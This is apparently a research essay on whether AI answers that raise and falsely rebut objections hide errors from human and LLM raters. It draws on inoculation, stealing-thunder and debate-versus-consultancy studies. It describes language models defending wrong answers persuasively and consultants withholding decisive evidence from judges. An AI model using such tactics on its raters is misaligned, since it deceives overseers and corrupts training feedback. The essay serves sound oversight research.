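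Suppose that a player accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before the game, and 55% and 26% afterwards. The fall from 40% to 26% looks like success. Signal detection theory, a method for separating people's ability to tell things apart from their general tendency to answer yes or no, gives a different verdict. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

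where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In this example d′ is 0.78 before the game and 0.77 after it. The player has become more suspicious but no better at spotting falsehoods.

Many studies cannot detect this. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis, combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Of these, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how much more credible people found real items than false ones. Researchers measured the effect immediately in 35 of the 42 studies.

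*Re-examining the bad news game* reports that *Bad News* players typically do not improve on the better measure, which is how well they tell true headlines from false ones. A reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that they instead become more inclined to reject headlines in general. One earlier experiment in India had found that the game did improve discrimination. *Re-examining the bad news game* followed that experiment's design but varied which headlines came before and after the game, and found no significant change in discrimination. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* notes that greater suspicion alone can make the game seem to work if the test uses false posts that look true at first and true posts that look doubtful.

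*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one kind of inoculation, which focused on accuracy, made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at identifying false statements that argue for delaying climate action. It did not help with true statements or with false ones that support climate action.

Fransen and colleagues distinguish such training from McGuire's inoculation, which always concerns a particular belief, so we can learn little from the *Bad News* results about what happens when an answer refutes a particular objection. But an experiment on raters would face the same measurement problem. If rebuttals raised approval of both right and wrong answers, raters would have become more lenient, and a developer might compensate by setting a higher standard. If rebuttals raised approval of only wrong answers, raters would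 have become worse at telling right from wrong, and a stricter standard could not restore that ability. An experiment would have to show raters right answers as well as wrong ones to distinguish these cases.

### Can inoculation protect a false belief?

Researchers usually use inoculation to protect beliefs they consider true or to build resistance to claims they consider false. Few experiments appear to have deliberately protected a false belief and then presented an accurate correction, which would be the closest match to a model defending its answer of 90% against the count of 1,000 people.

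The theory does not require the protected belief to be true. In McGuire's account, people resist an objection because it has come to seem implausible or because they have found reasons for their belief, and both can happen to someone who is mistaken. One of his truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis. Health authorities no longer recommend this, so by today's standards some of the objections his students learned to resist may have been right. However, he reported averages over all four beliefs, so his results do not show how well inoculation protected the belief about X-rays. Opinion of the truisms has also changed. When Fransen and colleagues piloted them with Dutch students, average belief ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 on the same 15-point scale.

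The refutations in these experiments also did not have to be sound to work. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda "without any necessary regard for the evidence or expert opinion", and Fransen and colleagues told theirs that the texts were not based on the truth. These results partly address a question left open by the studies of immediate agreement, which is whether false replies persuade as well as sound ones. But some of McGuire's refutations may have been correct anyway, and neither experiment compared good refutations with bad ones. Readers also could not check the supposed facts during the session, whereas a rater can check the claim that the 1% no longer applies by counting the healthy people.

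### From a believer to a rater

Inoculation protects a belief someone already holds, and many raters have no belief about the question when they open an answer. A rater who has never thought about medical tests reads the claim, the reasons and the rebuttal together, so the answer has to create the belief as well as defend it. McGuire's results are weak evidence about this rater. They apply much better to the physicians who confuse the detection rate with the chance of disease, because those physicians already find 90% obvious, and a false reply to the rarity objection would protect that view.

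McGuire's refutational passages stated the belief, named the objections and refuted them in one text, and they weakened those objections within the same session. Raters work under similar conditions, since they read everything together and judge within minutes. They don't have time for the slower process he described, in which people go away and collect reasons of their own. An LLM judge that reads each answer afresh has no such interval, and the experiments used only human participants. For raters, the best-supported part of the theory is therefore that a reply weakens the particular objection it answers. A reply may also protect against objections it doesn't mention, but McGuire found this in a single session only when supporting arguments came with the refutations.

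The greatest difference is that raters may never face the attack. Every attacked group in McGuire's experiment had to read a developed case against the belief. A rater usually works alone, so unless a second rater or an opposing model raises the objection, the rater has to think of it. A passing thought such as "isn't this disease rare?" is much weaker than a 600-word essay, so a refutation that withstands the essay could easily dispose of the thought. But people may hold on more firmly to objections they have worked out themselves. In Foster's pilot study, students who wrote arguments against a statement tended to move towards those arguments, and more of them had changed their opinion a week later than straight after writing. Nobody had replied to their objections, so the study doesn't show whether a reply would have undone the change.

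McGuire's attacks also differ from a decisive objection because they were essays that a reader might reasonably accept or reject. The count of 1,000 people shows anyone who follows it through that 90% is wrong, so a rater who does the count has strong grounds to abandon that answer no matter how many replies came before. The danger is that the reply persuades the rater not to start counting. Inoculation experiments do not measure this, because the researchers supply the full attack instead of leaving participants to look for it.

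## When would answering an objection hide an error, and when would it expose one?

To reject the 90% answer for the right reason, a rater working alone has to think of the disease's rarity and then judge that it defeats the answer. Naming the objection takes care of the first step, while a false reply makes the second less likely. A simple formula shows which effect is larger. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

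chance of catching the error = p × q

Here p is the chance that the rater thinks of the decisive objection, and q is the chance that the rater then judges it fatal.

### Silence, distraction or a false reply

Suppose that when an answer mentions no objection, 30% of raters think of the objection themselves, and 80% of those raters treat it as fatal. Raters then catch the error 24% of the time. If the answer names the objection and gives a false reply, everyone who reads that sentence is aware of the objection, so the catch rate is the share of them who still treat it as fatal. The reply therefore hides the error only if that share falls below 24%. If it falls to 15%, the reply hides the error from some raters who would have caught it. If it falls only to 40%, raters catch the error more often than before, even though the reply has halved the share who treat the objection as fatal.

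A trivial objection can lower p instead. If the remark about mixed-up laboratory samples distracts raters who would otherwise have thought of rarity, p might fall to 0.15 and the catch rate to 0.12. In this example, the distraction hides the error slightly better than the stronger of the two false replies, and it doesn't direct raters to the error.

An expert rater might have p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, and so catch the error about 86% of the time unaided. To compare the two raters, let k be the share of q that survives the false reply. The catch rate is k × q with the reply and p × q without it, so q cancels out:

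a false reply hides the error if k < p

| What the answer does | Non-expert catches the error | Expert catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no objection | 24% | 86% |
| Names the decisive objection, and the reply halves q | 40% | 48% |
| Names the decisive objection, and the reply cuts q by about four fifths | 15% | 18% |

With a non-expert rater, the reply is worth including only if it removes more than 70% of the objection's force, but with an expert it only has to remove more than 10%. The formula therefore predicts that naming the objection helps with raters who would have thought of it anyway and hurts with those who would not. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refuted objections lost about 89% of their force, which would be enough in both cases, but that figure describes changes in belief scores and can't simply be read as k.

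Expertise also makes a false reply easier to recognize. If the expert's q falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, k is about 0.95 and the reply backfires. The most vulnerable rater is probably someone between novice and expert, who has learned that rarity matters in medical testing but can't explain why the 1% still counts after a positive result.

The formula also assumes that raters who miss the objection would judge it as well as those who think of it. They may not, because failing to think of rarity often suggests a poor understanding of it. Suppose that 80% of the raters who think of rarity unaided judge it fatal, but only 20% of the others would do so even if the answer mentioned it without replying to it. The catch rate after mentioning it would then be 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38%, instead of 80%. A reply that halved this rate would reduce it to 19%, below the original 24%, so it would hide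 the error here even though it exposed the error in the first calculation.

The mix of raters also matters, because training responds to average approval. If a reply halves q for both kinds of rater in the table, it lowers the average catch rate once experts make up more than about 30% of the panel. Adding experts still helps catch errors, but it can lead to a false rebuttal getting higher average approval than leaving the objection out.

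### Objections the audience already knows

Persuasion researchers have tested a similar prediction. In *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*, Hass and Linder (1972) chose an issue new to their 150 participants and gave only some of them counterarguments. Among those who had counterarguments, a message that acknowledged them at the start persuaded more than one that acknowledged them at the end or not at all. Among those who had none, the order reversed, and the message was more persuasive when it left the objections out.

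Weston (1967), in *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, found a similar result when the message also rebutted the objections. Students read arguments for one side of a question about civil defence, and a week later read a message for the other side. Rebutting the arguments they already knew changed their attitudes more than giving supporting arguments alone. The change was smaller when the message also raised and rebutted objections they had not met before.

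Students' ratings of the source did not differ between messages as Weston had expected, and controlling for those ratings did not change the results. Weston had expected trust to explain the pattern, because a speaker who ignores objections the audience knows would look biased or ignorant. The findings count against trust, and in favour of readers' own counterarguments, as the reason refutation matters.

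Both experiments measured changes of opinion, not whether people found errors. Still, the results support the direction of the prediction. They also suggest that researchers studying rebuttals should find out beforehand which raters know the decisive objection, since opposite effects on those who know it and those who don't could cancel out.

### When a poor refutation backfires

In an experiment with 84 students who knew that a persuasive message was coming, Hass and Linder tried to make the message more persuasive by acknowledging counterarguments early, but it became less persuasive. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 134 participants, and they traced it to the passage about counterarguments, which turned out to be an inadequate refutation rather than an acknowledgement. They concluded that an adequate refutation, or even a plain acknowledgement of objections the audience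 already holds, may help a message, while an inadequate refutation may strengthen the audience's defences.

Such a reply can raise q. A rater who sees that the answer has dodged the point about rarity may become more certain that the point is fatal. In that case k is above 1, and naming the objection cannot hide the error from anyone. A reply that only fails to convince harms the answer less, but it still reveals the objection to raters who had not thought of it.

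The protection this offers depends on which replies readers can recognise as inadequate. "Rarity doesn't matter because the test is modern" would probably strike many raters as an evasion. The reply that the 1% no longer applies after a positive result is just as wrong, but it sounds like a technical rule. The finding therefore gives us reason to expect clumsy false replies to expose errors, but much less reason to expect polished ones to do so. Hass and Linder's conclusion is also about the audience's defences, not its ability to detect false statements.

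### What a weak objection implies

The example of the laboratory samples assumed that a trivial objection can lower p. The weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe the claim less, offers some indirect support for this. A release from Brown University (2011) describes five experiments on the effect that Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that year. They asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some people also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. Those people gave lower estimates, although others who saw only the sentence about the tax credit rated it as evidence in favour.

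The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the experiments, participants chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if a predicted event happened. The gamble is worth more on average if the event's chance is above one third. One event was a Republican takeover of the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence for it was a newspaper's endorsement of a Republican in a close race. People who read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble on the takeover.

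Fernbach and colleagues think this happens because people concentrate on the cause in front of them and neglect others. People who aren't told about the tax credit supply their own reasons why electric cars might spread, and those reasons are probably better. If objections work the same way, a rater who reads about mixed-up samples will find that risk small and feel reassured, whereas a rater given no objection might have thought of rarity. Sloman similarly suggested that one could undermine an opposing political position by emphasising its weakest argument. But the experiments tested weak reasons for a claim, so applying their results to weak reasons against one is an extrapolation.

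Another explanation is that people are making a sensible inference about the source. In a LessWrong discussion of the finding, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, one commenter argued that people should consider both the evidence and why someone reported it. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) had already worked this idea out with Bayes' rule in *Damned by Faint Praise*. If a mathematics teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree by writing only that he is punctual and dresses smartly, the reader notices that the teacher hasn't mentioned the pupil's mathematical ability. The omission counts against the pupil because the teacher would know if he were good at mathematics and would want to say so.

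Harris and colleagues tested this on 95 students. The same faint praise lowered ratings of the applicant when his mathematics teacher gave it, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. When the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability, adding that he was punctual raised the ratings slightly. The students seem to have considered what the source would know and would choose to mention.

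Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, examined the source's motives more directly with a game. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above five inches. A contestant sees all five, shows the judge one, and earns a reward if the judge says "longer". If the contestant always shows the longest stick, a six-inch stick is evidence against "longer", even though it looks like mild evidence for it. The other four sticks are at most six inches, so the average is probably nearer four.

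Before playing the judge, the 723 participants predicted which stick a contestant would show. Two thirds expected the strongest one. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided, while the remaining third's average stayed at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their mathematical model of the inference also fitted the data only slightly better than a model without reasoning about motives. The two explanations may both be right, with people neglecting alternatives in some situations and reasoning about the source in others.

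When a source presents weak objections to its own claim, the same reasoning leads to reassurance instead of suspicion. Let f be the chance, before reading the answer, that a fatal objection exists, and let d be the chance that the source would disclose it. If a source with nothing fatal to disclose always mentions only weak objections, then

P(fatal objection exists | only weak ones mentioned) = f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

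Suppose f, the chance that an answer has a fatal objection, is 0.40, and the source mentions only weak objections. If the source is an honest reporter who would disclose a fatal objection 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.64, or about 0.06. If the source is a persuader who would disclose one only 10% of the time, it falls only slightly, to 0.36 / 0.96, or about 0.38.

The rater's mistake is to treat a persuader as an honest reporter. It is reasonable to be reassured by a short list of minor problems if a careful colleague wrote it, but not if the writer gains from approval and chose the problems accordingly. A persuader's weak objection could even be a warning sign. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 40% chance that the persuader is hiding a fatal objection. If the persuader raises trivial objections 60% of the time when it is hiding one and 30% of the time when it is not, hearing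 a trivial objection should raise the rater's estimate to about 57%.

The reassurance is justified only if the source is honest and can recognise the objection. A language model that has made the common mistake about positive tests cannot disclose an objection it has not recognised. Its d may be as low as a persuader's, for the same reason that Harris and colleagues' students could learn very little from the tutor's silence about mathematics.

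People can make such allowances when they know the situation. Barnett and colleagues told participants what each contestant stood to gain, and the student readers knew who had written the reference. A rater who reads a calm explanation with a paragraph on possible problems has fewer signs that anyone is trying to persuade them. No experiment described here measured what people infer when a source raises only weak objections to its own claim.

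### Disclosing bad news first

Trial lawyers must choose whether to disclose a problem with their case or keep quiet about it. Some "steal thunder", which means revealing damaging information about themselves or their client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested this with students acting as jurors in two simulated trials. In the criminal trial, some students never learned of a damaging fact about the defendant, some heard it from the prosecutor, and some heard it from the defence lawyer before the prosecutor repeated it. The civil trial used a similar design, with a witness who volunteered the fact himself. In both trials, the information did less damage when the affected side disclosed it first.

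But studies of courtrooms and politics tended to find that people were most persuasive when the damaging information never came out, less persuasive when they disclosed it themselves, and least persuasive when someone else did, according to Kotowski's (2004) review of the research in *Persuasion Through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*. An unpublished study of people asking for a date was an exception. In that study, 70% agreed to the date when the person admitted to having a curable sexually transmitted disease, compared with 60% when they heard nothing about it and 50% when they learned of it from someone else.

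The courtroom pattern fits the formula. When the prosecutor is going to raise the fact anyway, p is 1 whatever the defence does, so the defence loses nothing by naming it and gains if doing so lowers q. When nobody else is likely to raise the fact, naming it may do more harm than good. This also helps reconcile the thunder experiments with O'Keefe's finding that mentioning objections without refuting them makes messages slightly less persuasive on average. O'Keefe compared messages that mention objections with messages that leave them out, while the thunder experiments mainly compare naming the fact oneself with having an opponent disclose it.

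Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked even when the side disclosing the information did not try to play it down. Mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. Kotowski later had 180 students read scenarios in which a person disclosed something damaging, with or without a refutation. He predicted that refuting it would make the person more credible and persuasive, but the results did not support his hypotheses. So part of the benefit may come from who raises a problem, regardless of how good the reply is. If so, a model answering the screening question could weaken the point about rarity just by raising it first, at least with raters who would have thought of it themselves.

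A study of companies comes closer to the worry that raters will stop looking. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is old news no news?*, found that when an organisation disclosed its own crisis, people paid less attention to later negative publicity, and what they did notice harmed its reputation less. These effects loosely resemble a fall in p and a fall in q. The resemblance is limited because later publicity, like the attacks in inoculation experiments, reaches people from outside. People may also sensibly skip an article about a scandal they already know of, but a rater who skips the count of 1,000 people misses the only thing that would settle the question.

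Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on trust. Williams and colleagues concluded that disclosure affected verdicts by making the source more credible, but Dolnik and colleagues' test did not confirm this. Kotowski objected that both teams had measured credibility without separating trustworthiness from expertise. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2024), Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues found over six experiments that people who explained why they were confessing, or how they had discovered their own wrongdoing, seemed more trustworthy and credible but no more expert. A model that describes how it checked its answer for problems might also seem more sincere without seeming more likely to be right. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those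 with a good one, much as two-sided advertisements worked mainly on sceptical buyers.

In Dolnik and colleagues' experiments, stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the mock jurors that the other side had used it on them. A rater who reads only one answer has no one to point out the tactic.

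## How do language models deal with objections when they argue, and what does an opponent change?

A second language model, arguing for a different answer, could do for a rater what the opposing lawyer did for the jurors. How much that matters depends on how readily models answer objections unprompted and how much an opponent improves the rater's judgement. Researchers have studied both questions, but few looked for preemptive rebuttals, so most of the evidence is indirect.

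### Rebuttals in ordinary essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models argue about contested public questions. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in a *New York Times* series (median length 352 words) and 448 longer replies from 61 *Boston Review* forums (median 1,150 words). Five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In the basic condition, the researchers asked for an essay that engaged with the issue and rested on evidence and reasoning. They did not mention objections, so the models included any rebuttals unprompted.

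Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the role of each paragraph. In a rebuttal paragraph, the writer defeats or undercuts an opposing position, and in a concession paragraph, the writer accepts that an opposing concern has force. The rebuttal label is broader than preemptive rebuttal because it also covers attacks on a rival view that do not answer an objection to the writer's own claim. The *Boston Review* writers were also replying to a lead essay, so some of their rebuttals answered what an opponent had already written.

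The labels are rough. Two of the researchers independently labelled 83 paragraphs and agreed exactly on 54.2% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.49. After they settled their differences, Gemini's labels matched theirs exactly for 51.3% of paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.44. Exact matches were harder because a paragraph could have several labels. The 83 paragraphs were also spread over eight roles, so they probably included few rebuttals. Random labelling errors would tend to make any difference between people and models look smaller, but a systematic error could create one, for instance if Gemini recognised rebuttals more easily in the tidy paragraphs that models write.

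Kim and colleagues report what tends to come before and after these paragraphs. The first row of the table shows how many times a sequence occurs per 100 runs of three consecutive paragraphs. The other rows show the share of rebuttals or concessions that were followed by a particular kind of paragraph.

| Sequence of paragraphs | *Times*, people | *Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
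|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, support, rebuttal | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rebuttal, then another rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Rebuttal, then a proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Concession, then support | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Concession, then a proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |

In both collections, models followed a thesis with brief support and then a rebuttal about three times as often as people did. If every *Times* essay had six paragraphs, and so four runs of three consecutive paragraphs, about one model essay in four would contain this sequence, compared with one human essay in eleven. Models seem to have a habit of arguing in this order, but this does not mean that they rebut more often overall, since people may put their rebuttals elsewhere.

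In the short essays, models usually spent one paragraph on a rebuttal and were twice as likely as people to go straight on to a proposal. People writing at a similar length were twice as likely to continue the rebuttal, so lack of space doesn't explain this. In the long essays the pattern reversed, and more than half of the models' rebuttals were followed by another. A rater is more likely to see something like the short essays, where the model raises an objection, answers it briefly and moves on to a recommendation.

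In the short essays, proposals also followed concessions twice as often when a model was writing. This count includes both writers who change their proposal to meet an objection and writers who only mention the objection. For example, after admitting that a reform would hurt rural hospitals, one writer might propose money for those hospitals, while another might propose the original reform unchanged.

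The models also hedged their overall positions more than the human writers did. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays in the basic condition. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued anything similar. The concession is sensible and weakens the argument almost not at all, because hardly anyone in such a debate would propose giving up essential hygiene.

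Kim and colleagues used six automatic evaluators to score 550 pairs of human and model essays from 140 debates. The essays in each pair had the same main argument. Two of the evaluators were reward models trained on human preferences. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2, favoured the model's side in 84.3% of debates when given only a summary of the main argument, and in 100% when given the full essays. For the other, ArmoRM, the share rose from 77.5% to 100%. An evaluator trained to judge creative writing showed no reliable preference. Evidently, the kind of reward model that developers use in training favours something about how models develop an argument. This could be the early rebuttals, but it could equally be fluency or orderly paragraphs, because the study did not vary these separately.

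These essays show how models treat objections when they argue. But the questions they address also have no answer key, so the essays cannot show whether a model treats an objection differently when the claim it defends is wrong.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Ajwani and colleagues measured how much more convincing explanations made wrong answers, and also examined the persuasion strategies used in the explanations. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each explanation for ten strategies, then repeated the analysis with a list of 40 techniques from other work. Neither list had a category for answering objections, so the study does not estimate how often models rebut objections when they defend wrong answers.

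Some of the ten strategies overlap with it. GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT generated the explanations, and each range below runs from the lowest model's result to the highest. The commonsense questions had five options. In the inference questions, the model had to label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Strategy | Commonsense questions | Inference questions |
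|---|---|---|
| Presenting the answer as better than its rivals | 79–90% | 20–37% |
| Using only favourable evidence, and ignoring or minimising the rest | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Reframing the question to suit the answer | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Logical fallacies, including straw men | 10–28% | 6–17% |

Comparison with rival answers was far more common for the commonsense questions, perhaps partly because of the prompts. Only the commonsense prompt required a separate sentence against each rival. It also told the model not to acknowledge that the other options were possible, which discourages concessions. Ajwani and colleagues suggest that the explanations may sound so confident because the prompts did.

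They also give no frequencies for explanations of correct answers, where they expect models to use the same strategies. Without that comparison, a rater could not treat any of these strategies as a sign of error.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 defended a wrong label by arguing against another wrong label instead of the correct one. The first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, so the correct label is "entailment". GPT-4, told to defend "neutral", admitted that the missing details "don't change the essential truth being conveyed". It then rejected "contradiction" because the second sentence does not oppose the first.

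GPT-4 is right to dismiss "contradiction", but that label was never a serious competitor. In the excerpt that Ajwani and colleagues print, it offers no argument against "entailment". Its admission is far more damaging than the weak concession that the screening test misses one sick person in ten, because if the missing details make no difference to the truth of the second sentence, the correct label is "entailment". Raters would find the error if they followed up the admission, but they might be reassured if they only noticed that the answer had considered an alternative.

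A model may be able to dismiss an alternative convincingly without having worked through it. As an abstract version of explaining a wrong answer, Ajwani and colleagues drew simple branching graphs, in which each branch led from a starting point to one answer, and asked models to give the path to a different answer. Success fell as the graphs grew, and when the points had random labels, it dropped to zero for every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Weaker models could still write fluent explanations, so the researchers concluded that some of the persuasiveness must come from word choice. However, the graph task only loosely resembles ordinary reasoning, and today's models are far stronger.

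### Adding an opponent

Experiments on consultancy and debate more closely resemble the rater's problem, because they record whether a judge accepts a wrong answer. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it, and no other model replies. In debate, two models argue for different answers before the same judge.

A consultant assigned to defend 90% in the screening problem could say that the 1% no longer applies after a positive result, and the judge would have to notice the error without help. In a debate, the opponent could answer with the rarity objection and the full count of 1,000 people. The judge would then not have to think of the objection alone, and would hear it again, in full, after the false reply. In the earlier formula, an opponent who states the decisive objection raises p, the chance that the rater thinks of it, to 1, and may also restore q,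 the chance that the rater judges it fatal.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. Its experiments used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge could not. To keep the arguments tied to the text, a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word.

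Michael and colleagues introduced this version of the test in 2023. According to Khan and colleagues, that work focused on human debaters and found no benefit when language models debated. Their 2024 study used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A preference model then picked the version most likely to persuade the judge.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
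|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These figures are the share of verdicts that were correct, and guessing would give 50%. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had selected them for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so ordinary raters might do worse.

Consultancy is the closer match to ordinary training, in which a rater reads one answer and approves or rejects it. Its accuracy averages two cases, because the consultant argues for the right answer in half of them and for the wrong answer in the other half:

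accuracy = ½ × (approval of right answers + rejection of wrong answers)

Since rejection is 1 minus approval, this rearranges to

approval of right answers − approval of wrong answers = 2 × accuracy − 1

When judges approved or rejected a single answer, humans approved right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and language models only 8. If approval earned 1 point and rejection 0, a right answer would earn an average of only 0.08 points more than a wrong one from a language model judge. In debate, where the judge picks one of two answers, the same calculation gives a difference of 76 percentage points for humans and 52 for language models.

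Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive without retraining them, by picking the version of each argument that the judge would probably like best. Selecting from more versions made debate more accurate but made consultancy, which has no opponent, less accurate, so the gap between the two widened. Consultancy became less accurate because selection helped consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback are already good at defending correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

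Stronger LLM judges did clearly better in debates but hardly any better in consultancies, where a single advocate argues. Similarly, having GPT-4-Turbo judge each case several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about 4 points in debates but slightly reduced it in consultancies. Pooling the verdicts of different people, however, improved accuracy in every version of the test. A plausible reason is that different people are less likely to miss the same thing than one model asked repeatedly.

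### Why judges accepted wrong answers

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human judgements and noted the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant typically quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get any, and they then had no good way to tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence.

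A rater faces the same problem when a source that wants approval mentions only weak objections. The researchers noted excessive trust, where the judge sided with the consultant without plausible evidence, in only 14% of these cases. Most of the misled judges had looked for the objection but could not find it.

The categories do not record how often a consultant raised an objection and answered it falsely, so they give no direct evidence about preemptive rebuttal. They do suggest that leaving out an objection is a strong strategy when the rater cannot see the evidence for it. A consultant who knows that one sentence in the story refutes its answer has little reason to quote and rebut that sentence, since the judge is unlikely to find it otherwise. In the screening problem, every rater has seen the 1% because it is part of the question, so a model has more to gain from a false reply to it.

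In consultancy, the consultant also had to respond to questions, which came from a person in one version of the test and from GPT-4-Turbo in another. In tests with LLM judges, consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive as the number of rounds rose. Most raters can't ask questions, so these accuracy figures could overstate how well a rater would do when scoring a single finished answer.

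In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor evidence, and in 26% that debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments. The overall error rates imply about 60 wrong verdicts in debates, so inadequate responses affected roughly 15 of them. An opponent protects the judge only if it finds the decisive objection and presses it. In the screening problem, an opponent that used its turn to argue about mixed-up samples would leave the false reply about rarity unanswered, and the judge might even conclude that nobody had found a better objection.

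In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in it. The objection was in the text but made no difference to these judges, so p, the chance that a rater takes in the objection, can stay below 1 even when an opponent states it.

### Is it the opponent's reply that helps?

An opponent changes several things at once, so judges' better performance in debates does not show that they benefit from having false replies exposed. The judge also sees evidence for the other answer and can compare how well each advocate supports its case. To keep debates from winning merely by containing more text, Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, giving a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150. They did not compare these debates with otherwise identical ones in which the debaters could not answer each other.

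Two of their other tests give partial evidence against the simple explanation. The first varied the number of rounds. In the opening round the debaters write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. They can criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third. If answering the opponent were the main benefit, accuracy should rise over these rounds. With LLM judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell markedly after the second.

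The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing a case for each answer, although a debater can still attack the rival answer in its opening statement, before the opponent has defended it. Khan and colleagues infer that debaters defending wrong answers became more persuasive to LLM judges as the rounds went on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate individual arguments to choose the best version, it rated those for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds.

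In the second test, they removed either the quotations or the arguments. LLM judges were least accurate when they saw arguments without the quotation system, because advocates of wrong answers could then invent things more easily. The judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, so that no debater could explain away a damaging passage or say why the opponent's passage was misleading. On this task, the opponent may have helped most by quoting passages that the other side would have left out.

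Human judges may use debates differently from LLM judges. Sixteen of the 21 human judges completed a survey during the preparatory tests. None of them said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. This suggests that they gained something from the replies, although 81% also said they relied mostly on quotations. Self-reports are weaker evidence than a test that varies the number of rounds, which the researchers ran only with LLM judges.

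A cleaner experiment would show every judge the same evidence for both answers and the same false reply to the decisive objection. In one version, the opponent would respond to that reply. In the other, it would use the same number of words to further support its own answer. The difference between the versions would show what restating the objection contributes.

The texts would have to be equally long because LLM judges are biased towards longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer ones won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They also found that judges favoured length even when the argument was worse. Adding a paragraph of rebuttal makes an answer longer, so it might gain an LLM judge's approval without weakening any objection.

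### When the judge already has the evidence

In the story questions, a judge who has not read the story depends on the debaters for facts, whereas a rater who has read the screening question already has every number needed to reach 9%. An opponent in the screening problem can therefore draw attention to the right calculation but has no missing fact to supply.

In earlier experiments, Khan and colleagues tested debate with judges who had the same information and ability as the debaters. GPT-4 argued for two possible answers and another copy of GPT-4 judged, on ten sets of questions. On every set except one built around common misconceptions, debate produced lower accuracy than having the model answer the question directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 could not weigh the arguments well enough.

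These results are old, and the comparison was with answering alone rather than with consultancy, so an opponent might still be much better than a lone advocate on such questions. But the results show that the large gains on the story questions do not automatically carry over to problems that a judge could solve unaided. The misconceptions set, TruthfulQA, is an exception, since the 90% answer is also a common misconception, but one favourable result out of ten is too little evidence to generalise from.

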